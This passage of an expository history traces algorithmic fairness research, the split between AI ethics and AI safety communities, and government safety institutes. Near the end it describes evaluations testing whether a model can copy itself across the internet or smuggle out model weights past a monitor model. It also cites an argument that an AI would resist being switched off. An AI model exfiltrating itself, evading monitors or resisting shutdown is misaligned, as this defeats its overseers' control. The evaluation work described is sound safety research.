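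ProPublica therefore seems to have contributed publicity and a dataset more than a new idea. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024) sorted 1,570 papers from computer science and law, and noted a rise in work on criminal risk assessment in the years after the article. Papers about hiring also increased after the news in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped a recruitment tool that favoured men. This second case strengthens the evidence that news coverage influenced what researchers studied, though both subjects were growing anyway.

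Some subjects without a famous case received little research. Lenders and Oloo found only eight papers in 15 years about discrimination against disabled people. This subject would have been hard to study even after a scandal, because disabilities vary enormously and many people prefer not to disclose them. Lenders and Oloo also found just 12 papers on policing, which had attracted plenty of protest. Publicity may lead to more research when researchers can also get the data.

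### Gender Shades and the company audits

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research ran their own tests of commercial software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman, rather than reanalysing somebody else's records.

"Gender Shades" first examined two existing collections of faces used to test facial analysis software. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. An unbalanced test can hide a high error rate for the smaller group. If a program misclassifies 1% of lighter faces and 20% of darker ones, its overall error rate on a collection with 80% lighter faces is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%. On a balanced collection it would be 10.5%.

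Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced collection from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They classified each person's skin on a scale from dermatology, then tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that sells Face++. They reported the results for four groups, defined by skin type and gender. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

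The companies learned of the results before the public did, and all three soon released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and added two companies that had not been in the first one. The error rates for women with darker skin were:

| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
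| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

This is good evidence that the audit changed the products, since the companies it had named scored better than those it had not. It isn't conclusive, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in the first audit, and they might have been improving too. The named companies could also have tuned their software to photographs like those in the test. Still, little academic research on fairness has had such visible results. Officials in Broward County, by contrast, told ProPublica that neither the investigation nor the later research had led them to change how they used COMPAS.

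Error rates cannot settle whether anyone should use facial recognition at all. A program that recognises everyone equally well may be more useful to a police force that wants to identify protesters. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until there was a national law. The audits had made the technology's faults well known, but the companies acted at the height of the protests, two years after Gender Shades.

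### From a workshop to FAccT

The field's main conference also began before ProPublica's investigation, as a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Hardt and Solon Barocas, who studied the social effects of data mining, organised it in Montreal in December 2014. The workshop met every year, and in February 2018 a separate conference with a similar name opened in New York. Gender Shades appeared in the proceedings of that first conference. The conference later joined the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, and became known as FAccT.

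The new conference had dropped "machine learning" from its name so that it could cover other kinds of systems and other disciplines. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, checked how far it had succeeded. They sorted all 224 papers from 2018 to 2021 by subject, traced who cited whom, and sent a questionnaire to people who had written, reviewed or organised for the conference. (One of the authors was Kleinberg, whose impossibility proof had become a standard reference in the field.)

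Fairness appeared in 69% of the papers, transparency and accountability in 26% each, and long-term impact in 17%, with some papers counted under more than one subject. Most fairness papers concerned differences in outcomes between groups, and few looked at whether the procedure itself was fair. Laufer and colleagues concluded that an outsized focus on machine learning and quantitative fairness work had displaced discussion of policy and governance.

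Some respondents to the questionnaire complained sharply. One could not remember a single FAccT paper unconnected with machine learning. But only 60 of the 918 people invited replied, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. Of the 54 who described their politics, two-thirds called themselves liberal and none called themselves conservative or libertarian. The responses therefore cannot be used to estimate how common these complaints were.

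### Did "bias" narrow the field to metrics?

Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, argued that fairness researchers had mistaken statistical conditions for fairness itself, and that these conditions had become "ubiquitous" since the COMPAS dispute. They said researchers had compared black and white defendants but paid little attention to how often COMPAS was wrong about both, or to whether courts should sentence people by predicted risk. A sentence may aim to punish, to deter others, to rehabilitate the offender or to protect the public by confining them. COMPAS helps only with the last of these, and a judge who sees a risk score may give that aim too much weight.

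Green and Hu also disliked the phrase "impossibility of fairness", which suggests that every choice is equally defensible. Kleinberg and Chouldechova had proved that certain statistics cannot all be balanced at once, which shows only that there is no easy choice.

Researchers' use of ProPublica's data supports part of this criticism. COMPAS became a standard test for new methods, so researchers could publish papers using it without knowing much about courts. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that the journalists had removed people they could not follow for two full years if those people had no new arrest, but had mistakenly kept those who did. This left 998 extra people in the file and raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. ProPublica's main finding survived, because the false positive rate depends only on people with no new arrest. But the file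 had been public for three years, and many researchers had used it without noticing the mistake.

It is less certain how much of the field worked this way. In the FAccT study, 13 of the 75 papers that used a ready-made dataset (17.3%) used COMPAS. A conference with "fairness" in its name will publish a lot about fairness, and the 69% includes both papers that propose metrics and papers that criticise them. Laufer and colleagues also found that more papers used qualitative methods such as interviews (32.9%) than quantitative empirical methods such as experiments (18.9%).

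Defenders of the field can point out that it had partly corrected itself within those four years. The conference's papers on accountability became more prominent every year. In 2019 it published a proposal for "model cards", short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. The next year it published a procedure for companies to audit their own systems before release. Others in the field worked on "datasheets", which record where a dataset came from and what it leaves out, and on recourse, meaning what a person could do to get a different decision. AI companies still publish documents similar to model cards with their new systems.

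Some of these remedies depend on metrics. A model card that reports error rates separately for women with darker skin applies Gender Shades' method to another model. The metrics also led some researchers to ask when a machine should leave a decision to a person. According to the later survey by the co-author of the impossibility proof, several researchers designed systems that decide some cases and pass the rest to a person. If such a system keeps only cases in which both groups have the same base rate, it can satisfy all three conflicting conditions for those cases. This moves the conflict to the person who receives the difficult cases, but it also makes the division of work between people and machines a technical question, as Christiano's proposal about oversight had done.

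Fairness research gradually broadened. Lenders and Oloo found that the share of fairness papers about classification, in which a system sorts people into categories such as high and low risk, fell from about 64% in 2018 to 46% in 2023. The share about a particular domain, such as health or employment, rose from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023. They found only 13 papers about generative AI, systems that produce text or images, although chatbots were already popular by the end of the period. They classified papers by title and abstract, and their search terms may have favoured classification, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the trend.

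Even work on recidivism has moved away from the original question. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) examines how long people go before they reoffend, rather than only whether they do so within a fixed period, and considers causes of racial disparities outside the algorithm. Green and Hu had called for such attention to social conditions seven years earlier. The paper is still a statistical study, so researchers could ask a wider question without giving up measurement.

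The bias framing seems to have narrowed what many technical researchers worked on for a few years, while bringing many more people into the field. These effects are connected because a metric gives newcomers from machine learning a familiar kind of problem, and some of those newcomers later worked on audits and documentation. The FAccT study cannot show what they would have studied without the framing. If they would otherwise have done ordinary machine learning, their papers on fairness metrics did not displace papers on the regulation of courts.

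### Industry money

Researchers may also have focused on metrics because this suited the companies that paid for research. In March 2019 the US National Science Foundation announced a joint programme with Amazon on fairness in AI, to which each would give up to $10 million over three years. The foundation, not Amazon, chose the winners through its usual review. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler still objected in *Nature* that the arrangement lent Amazon the foundation's legitimacy and weakened public research as a counterweight to industry. Two months before the announcement, Raji and Buolamwini had published their finding that Amazon's software performed poorly, which the company disputed. The programme was probably not a response to that finding, because one of this size would normally take longer than two months to arrange.

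Rodrigo Ochigame made a broader accusation that December in the online magazine The Intercept. *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* argued that technology companies had promoted and funded talk of ethics to avoid legal restrictions. On this account, a company would much rather adjust its product's error rate than face a law against selling the product. Ochigame had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab and knew its dealings with companies firsthand. But one person's experience at one laboratory cannot establish why researchers elsewhere chose their subjects, and much of the work on fairness began before the companies took an interest.

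*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. They examined computer scientists at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could identify had received money from large technology companies. The comparison is weaker on motive, because lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that showed how they had used research to create doubt, and nobody has a similar archive for AI ethics. The figures also measure only how common the funding was, not whether it changed anyone's conclusions. Testing that would require comparing similar researchers with and without the money, the kind of comparison Hegde and Sampat made for lobbying and rare diseases.

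Financial ties do not always have the expected effect. Gebru worked for Microsoft when she helped publish the company's error rates, and Cynthia Dwork worked there when she studied fair classification. The Arnold Foundation, which had developed its own risk score, helped fund ProPublica, as *Machine Bias* acknowledged. The counts were public, so anyone who suspected the foundation of trying to damage a competitor could check them. However, Gebru lost her next job, at Google, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper that criticised large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her.

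Members of FAccT also worried about industry. One survey respondent wrote that "some questions are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research," and another suggested stricter disclosure of funding. Laufer and colleagues found that most of the conference's work on accountability concerned self-governance, such as auditing tools and industry standards, and very little concerned regulation or how to enforce it. This pattern would fit Ochigame's argument, but computer scientists may also write about auditing tools because they know how to build them, and legal scholars have other places to publish. Government money could also shape the choice of subjects, as later cuts to US research grants showed.

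## How AI safety and AI ethics became separate communities (2018 to 2023)

In early 2020 people could still treat AI safety and AI ethics as one subject. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) put very different groups under a single heading, "Ethics and safety". They included the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where Stuart Russell led work on alignment, and the AI Now Institute in New York, which studied the social effects of systems already in use. By the summer of 2023 journalists were asking about a "schism" between the two fields.

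In *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* (2023), the linguist Emily Bender objected to calling the divide between AI safety and AI ethics a schism, because the two groups had never been one. Their history mostly supports her. Research on fairness came from educational testing and data mining, while AI safety grew out of worries about superintelligence among philosophers, donors and a few computer scientists. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), Dean, Gilbert and colleagues also wrote that the two fields "lack a common origin". Gilbert worked at Stuart Russell's AI safety centre, so people on both sides held this view.

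The AI safety and AI ethics communities had little contact at first, but by 2023 many of their members were opponents. Much of what happened in between was boundary work, in which researchers argued over which field the dangers of AI belonged to. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that much depends on such boundaries, including what newcomers read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult.

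### "Near-term" and "long-term" risks

For several years, people distinguished the fields by time horizon, assigning "near-term" risks to ethics researchers and "long-term" risks to safety researchers. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) added that the fields also defined disaster differently, as extinction in AI safety and as inequality in fair machine learning. They called the fields "siloed" and wanted graduate students to work together on public-interest problems as part of their training.

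The labels "near-term" and "long-term" were a poor way to divide the subject. In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that they mixed up four questions: whether a system exists yet, when its effects will occur, how certain they are and how extreme. Face recognition, for example, already exists, but it could help keep a dictatorship in power for a century. The labels were also mildly insulting, since "near-term" suggests short-sightedness and "long-term" suggests that a problem can wait.

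Some researchers already worried that distant risks were getting too much attention. Kate Crawford, a founder of AI Now, and the legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* in 2016 that AI research had a "blind spot" about the effects of existing systems. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark had written books full of "wonderful stories", and that this made their subject easy to talk about but did not make it the greatest risk.

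### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

In 2020 Bender and her student Angelina McMillan-Major wrote a paper with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* criticised large language models, the technology behind later chatbots, for using a great deal of energy and for learning from so much text that nobody could document what was in it. It also warned that readers would see meaning in fluent text where there was none. The "stochastic parrot" of the title is a model that strings words together according to probability, without reference to what they mean.

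Google's managers said the paper ignored relevant research, and told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She left that December, in the disputed circumstances already described, and Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. FAccT, the main conference on fairness, published the paper in March 2021.

Gebru's dispute was with her employer, not with AI safety researchers, but it helped to separate the two communities. At the end of 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the Ford and MacArthur foundations gave it $1 million each. This gave critics of the large AI companies an institute that did not depend on those companies for money.

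The dispute also caused resentment. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and his warnings received a great deal of attention. When *Rolling Stone* asked him about the risks Gebru had raised, he answered that machines much smarter than people were "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination" (quoted in Silva).

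### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's best-known letter, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduced the letter's questions, which included whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots* as supporting research, although that paper had warned that people would wrongly imagine a mind behind the text language models produce.

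The four replied on 31 March. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. The summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

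Both groups wanted AI companies to be restrained, and they shared a few proposals, but they disagreed about the cause of the danger. The letter attributed it to the growing power of AI systems, which a pause could address, while the reply attributed it to the conduct of companies, which could keep doing harm with their existing systems during a six-month pause.

The two communities also distrusted each other's motives. Axbom (2023) quotes the reply's description of the Future of Life Institute as a "longtermist organization" (one that gives great weight to the distant future) whose vision includes colonising space. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) observed that the tensions were several years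 old but had become much more visible with the letters and press coverage.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics found the list of signatories itself suspicious, because some of them sold the technology they were warning about.

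### The critics' case

Critics mainly argued that talk of extinction diverted attention and money from harms that were already happening. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in *Scientific American*, Bender and Alex Hanna of DAIR listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography among these harms. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 also argued that fear of powerful AI encouraged countries to race to develop it and let a small group of executives dominate the debate about regulation.

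*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by four AI researchers in Noema, explained how concern about extinction might divert attention from more tangible problems. Institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from one another about what to attend to. The essay also called extinction extremely unlikely, because a hostile superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated. It argued that researchers could reduce the remaining risk by working on tangible problems "without explicitly making existential risk a global priority".

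That last claim directly challenges the extinction framing, but Critch and Krueger's 2020 agenda is some evidence against the claim, because it started from extinction and arrived at questions that more cautious agendas had left out. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) also doubted that people could rely on intervening late, since a superintelligence might earn money on financial markets or persuade people to help it. Intervening before anyone builds such a machine is more reliable, and the pause letter tried to do that.

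Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres objected to the ideas behind the warnings. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that these beliefs explain why companies want to build artificial general intelligence at all. They trace the bundle's notion of intelligence to the eugenicists, who ranked people by their supposed quality and wanted to breed better ones. They also argue that the bundle ties utopia to apocalypse, because a technology that could create paradise could also destroy everyone, and that fear of this destruction becomes a reason to build the technology before somebody else does.

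In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questioned whether a label for such loosely connected beliefs explained anything. An idea's origins also cannot show whether it is true. The strength of Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would resist being switched off, for example, does not depend on who believes it.

Beliefs about the future do affect priorities, however. Bostrom's case for reducing the risk of extinction by even a millionth of a percentage point depended on counting future people, which made that reduction worth 100 million lives. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, it is worth 80 lives, and somebody who rejects longtermism could reasonably spend the money on preventing wrongful arrests instead. But people can worry about extinction without being longtermists, because a project that reduced the risk by a full percentage point would be worth 80 million lives even if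 only people alive today count.

### The defenders' case

Defenders replied that severe risks deserve attention even when unlikely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered the *Nature* editorial with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Very few people had been working on catastrophic risk from AI, and the main institutes studying it still had small budgets in 2015.

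They also argued that the two kinds of work could support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggested ways AI might affect other threats to humanity without becoming superintelligent. For example, if recommendation software spreads false rumours during a pandemic, work on misinformation also addresses a catastrophic risk.

Tegmark was less accommodating. When an interviewer asked him in 2023 about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". This is true, but it would not persuade people misidentified by face recognition systems that he was an ally.

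### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

The charge of distraction combines three claims: the public worries less about present harms, funders pay less for work on them, and fewer researchers study them. Any of these could be true without the others.

Swoboda and colleagues split the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into two steps. The talk would have to cause something, such as more investment in AI or laws aimed only at future systems, and this would have to draw effort away from present harms. They found little support for either step. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and much of the alarm. Their own evidence is weak in places, because examples such as California's laws on deepfakes cannot show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned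 extinction. One coauthor, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.

The evidence about public concern is much better. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with short texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ only in content.

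Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely these were within ten years and how much impact they would have. Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If it had also distracted them, their ratings of immediate harms should have been lower than the control group's. The differences were:

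| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment to measure it | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |

The drop of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold chance would produce three or four apparent effects even if none were real. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the threshold (P = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger June sample. The increase in February was the only difference in the table that remained significant after the correction. People in June also considered AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

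These experiments measured public concern, not grants. Participants saw five headlines once and used a rating scale, which let them report more worry about everything, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget cannot spend more on everything. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post sympathetic to fears of extinction, nevertheless took the result to mean that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reads the result more carefully, as evidence against distraction of individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

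Other evidence suggests that the public responds fairly weakly to warnings about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy groups, wrote that messages about extinction had "not produced sustained mobilization". In their tests, people responded more to threats to jobs, relationships and mental health.

*Attention on existential risk from AI*, a 2023 post by Grunewald, who works in AI governance, examined Google searches. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, those for Bender rose by an estimated 0.4 and those for copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other estimates were indistinguishable from zero, although searches for "AI ethics" fell slightly. All of the estimates depend on a simple causal model that Grunewald admits is wrong, because other events could have moved several of these searches at once.

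### Money and research effort

Grunewald also looked at grants from two major supporters of AI ethics. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded after her work on face recognition. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

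These figures rule out a sudden collapse, but they cannot show whether the grants would have been larger without the warnings. Grunewald's list includes no new MacArthur grant to DAIR after the first, and foundations can take a long time to change what they fund. Direct competition is more likely in organisations that pay for both kinds of work, such as AI companies, which rarely publish their internal research budgets.

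Ethics research also grew. Silva counted 318 ethics papers at ten conferences in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, and their share of all papers stayed between 5% and 7%. Safety research overtook ethics only because it grew much faster. But at the general machine-learning and language conferences, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025, so a student who attended only those would have seen more safety research than ethics research.

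The strongest version of the distraction claim, that fear of extinction deprives work on present harms of the resources it needs, therefore does not fit the evidence. A weaker version could still be true. Some of the money and people that arrived after 2022 might have gone to AI ethics if the extinction framing had not attracted them.

### How the safety community recruits

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, examines how people come to join the AI safety community, which it describes as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The paper begins with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do good. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about the future of AI, and takes a job building language models. Only later does the student realise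 that one community has informed most of these decisions.

The ethnography describes four practices that keep this community together. Career advisers and members of web forums bring in newcomers and tell them which problems matter most. Forecasters estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is, which makes the work feel urgent. Researchers turn the community's moral concerns into technical problems in papers, often posted on the same forums. Prize competitions pay outsiders to work on questions the community's members have chosen.

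A few donors provided much of the AI safety community's funding. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for a large expansion through the FTX Future Fund. That September the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its view of AI's risks. His exchange collapsed two months later and the fund dissolved. The community continued without it, which suggests that no single donor was indispensable by then.

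Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out parallel communities, so their study cannot show that AI safety is unusually closed. Ethics researchers also have their own conferences, reading lists and preferred foundations. But AI safety developed largely outside universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes it as a "radical experiment in scientific organization" that may be creating problems. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample is tiny and has no ethics papers for comparison, but a community that checks its own work should probably want a better result.

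### Whose harm counts as a safety problem?

The boundary also depends on what "safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the "manifest" concept, which people think they use, from the "operative" concept, which they actually apply. Suppose a laboratory defines AI safety on its website as preventing harm from AI, but its managers send every proposal about biased hiring software to another department. The laboratory's operative concept of safety is then narrower than the manifest one on its website.

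Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to apply the broad definition. Safety researchers often describe their work as preventing catastrophes that future systems might cause, or as a branch of safety engineering, and both descriptions marginalize bias, privacy and misinformation. Under the broad definition, funders would judge every project by how much harm it could prevent, and politicians seeking advice on AI safety would consult both communities.

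This would settle what to call the research. To decide what to fund, a funder would still have to compare a harm that is sure to affect thousands of people with a small chance that everyone is killed, and the two communities disagree about how to make that comparison.

Silva's *Whose Safety?*, from November 2026, examines how the narrow definition affects companies' practices. Leading AI developers publish frameworks that specify which dangerous abilities would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. Most of these cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not racial harm. A model that systematically disadvantaged black housing applicants would therefore not trigger those safeguards. Silva found two exceptions. Nvidia's framework refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers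 discriminatory results in ordinary use.

A company may deal with discrimination under other policies, and the law often forbids it, so its absence from these frameworks does not show that nobody is checking for it. Silva is more concerned about the effect on research. The frameworks influence which tests companies build, and those tests influence which research is funded and published.

Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva identified, eight mentioned race and none named black communities. These counts are low partly because Silva's definition assigned most work on social bias to ethics. Silva therefore also checked the wording of 254 papers about race, regardless of field, and only three described racial harm as a safety problem. Some of the 254 studied safety measures and found, for example, that toxicity filters and alignment training harmed speakers of African American English, but still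 presented this as a matter of ethics.

The narrow definition is not a good description of published safety research either. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were about keeping control of AI systems, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risks. (Silva read only titles and abstracts from conferences, and much safety research appears elsewhere.)

### Attempts to bring the groups together

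In *Views on AI Aren’t Binary — They’re Plural*, Bristow and colleagues argued that the two camps were partly a stereotype, since many people care about both sets of problems. They made five proposals:

- Build institutions with separate teams for different concerns.
- Bring people from many backgrounds into joint projects.
- Test disputed claims empirically where possible.
- Say so publicly when the other side is right.
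- Give the public a say in decisions about AI, such as how companies design and adjust their models.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did the third of these for one disputed claim, but the dispute continued. A year and a half later, Silva still argued that AI safety had "shifted political focus" away from present harms. The experiments could not refute this because they had not measured politicians' attention. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, is now a venue for joint projects.

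Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that a shared conference can still leave the two fields in "compartmentalized coexistence", in which people from both attend the same events but speak on separate panels and keep their agendas unchanged. This is more polite than trying to discredit the other side, but researchers in each field can end up rediscovering what those in the other already know, and problems that belong partly to both can go unstudied.

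They propose starting with particular problems and leaving the philosophical differences for later. Their comparison of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Agreement at that level is easy because almost nobody opposes transparency. They also make more demanding suggestions, such as having researchers from both fields design tests of AI systems together. A toxicity filter that misclassifies a dialect as abuse would be a good place to start, because safety researchers know how to build the filter and ethics researchers know how to find out whose speech it wrongly blocks.

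## Governments take up the language of safety, then security (from 2023)

The signatories of the 22-word extinction statement of May 2023 wanted governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They did not specify a cause or a remedy, which made it easy for people with different views to sign but left governments to decide what to do.

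In November 2023 the British and American governments both announced "AI safety" institutes to test the most capable models. By the middle of 2025 both had removed the word "safety" from the institutes' names. The renaming offers a way to check whether a framing affects research or only what people call it, by looking at whether the institutes' work changed too.

### The Bletchley summit

In April 2023, before the statement appeared, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a taskforce on large general-purpose models, with an initial £100 million. In June he announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety, and in November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. This was its third name in seven months, but the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* describes the body's purpose as unchanged.

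According to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the taskforce was also responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities. The department took back those jobs, and the institute kept only the safety research. The extinction statement therefore cannot explain why the taskforce existed, but the warnings of that spring probably helped turn it into a safety institute.

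The UK government focused the summit, held at Bletchley Park, on two kinds of risk from the most advanced models: misuse, such as help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control. Officials wrote that this was "not to minimise" wider harms to society, which other international bodies were already discussing. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. The UK AI Safety Institute reported that eleven countries and the leading AI companies also agreed to work together on testing.

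Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, attributed most of this activity to the technology itself, calling the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". She also quoted the mathematician I. J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Good had worked at Bletchley and later described the intelligence explosion that the 2009 panel of AI researchers doubted. Donelan's account is consistent with the suspicion that better AI systems drove both the campaigning and the government's response.

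### Why officials wanted tests

DSIT's officials had practical reasons to choose testing. Companies carried out most evaluations of the leading models themselves, without a common standard, and nobody outside the companies could verify the results. Some tests also required very sensitive knowledge. For example, a university would need someone who knows how to make a chemical weapon to check whether a model's instructions for making one are correct.

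Testing also made it possible to avoid the argument about extinction. Donelan wanted to move the discussion on from "the speculative and philosophical". People who disagree about whether AI could kill everyone can still agree to test whether a particular model can break into a computer network. The 2015 open letter had brought AI researchers together in much the same way.

The idea came from researchers, many of them at AI companies. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), whose contributors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, appeared in the same month as the extinction statement. It proposed dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause severe harm, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) recommended that developers assess a model's dangerous capabilities and how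 controllable it is. It also suggested that researchers might learn to predict dangerous capabilities from a model's size and training data, so that companies could avoid building some models.

A test is more useful to a government if somebody has decided in advance what score would be too high. Otherwise a company can find a reason to release a model it has already spent heavily on. British officials set no such threshold, and wrote that their evaluations were not pass-or-fail tests and that the institute would neither declare a system safe nor take responsibility for its release. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set their own thresholds, which left them to decide how much of the danger measured by the institute was acceptable.

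### How to build a dangerous-capability evaluation

UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, describes how the institute tests models for hacking:

1. Staff work with cybersecurity and intelligence officials to describe how an attacker might use a model to do serious damage.
2. They list the skills the model would need, such as finding a flaw in a program or writing malicious software.
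3. They write tasks for each skill, from easy ones to ones that need roughly an expert's ability. By then they had more than 80 automated evaluations.
4. Experts work with the model at length to see how much more it can do with skilled help.
5. Staff relate the results to harm outside the laboratory. They planned, for instance, to compare novices who have a model with novices who have only the internet. Researchers call the difference "uplift".

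The institute also studies large dangers by testing the smaller skills they would require. It had built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet without help. In one, the model must smuggle out the files that contain a trained model while doing legitimate work, and another model watches for signs of theft. Such tests use imitation websites and networks.

Suppose an attack on a company has four independent stages, and a model succeeds at them 90%, 80%, 70% and 20% of the time. It completes the whole attack 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2 ≈ 10% of the time. If a new version succeeded at the last stage 80% of the time and was otherwise the same, it would complete about 40% of attacks. This would look like a sudden jump to testers who had measured only complete attacks. Measuring each stage would have shown them beforehand that one weak skill was holding the model back. A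 criminal who could do the last stage unaided would already have had about a 50% chance of completing the attack with the old version. If the threshold were 25%, the old version would pass when working alone and fail when working with that criminal, so a threshold means little unless it specifies who is using the model.

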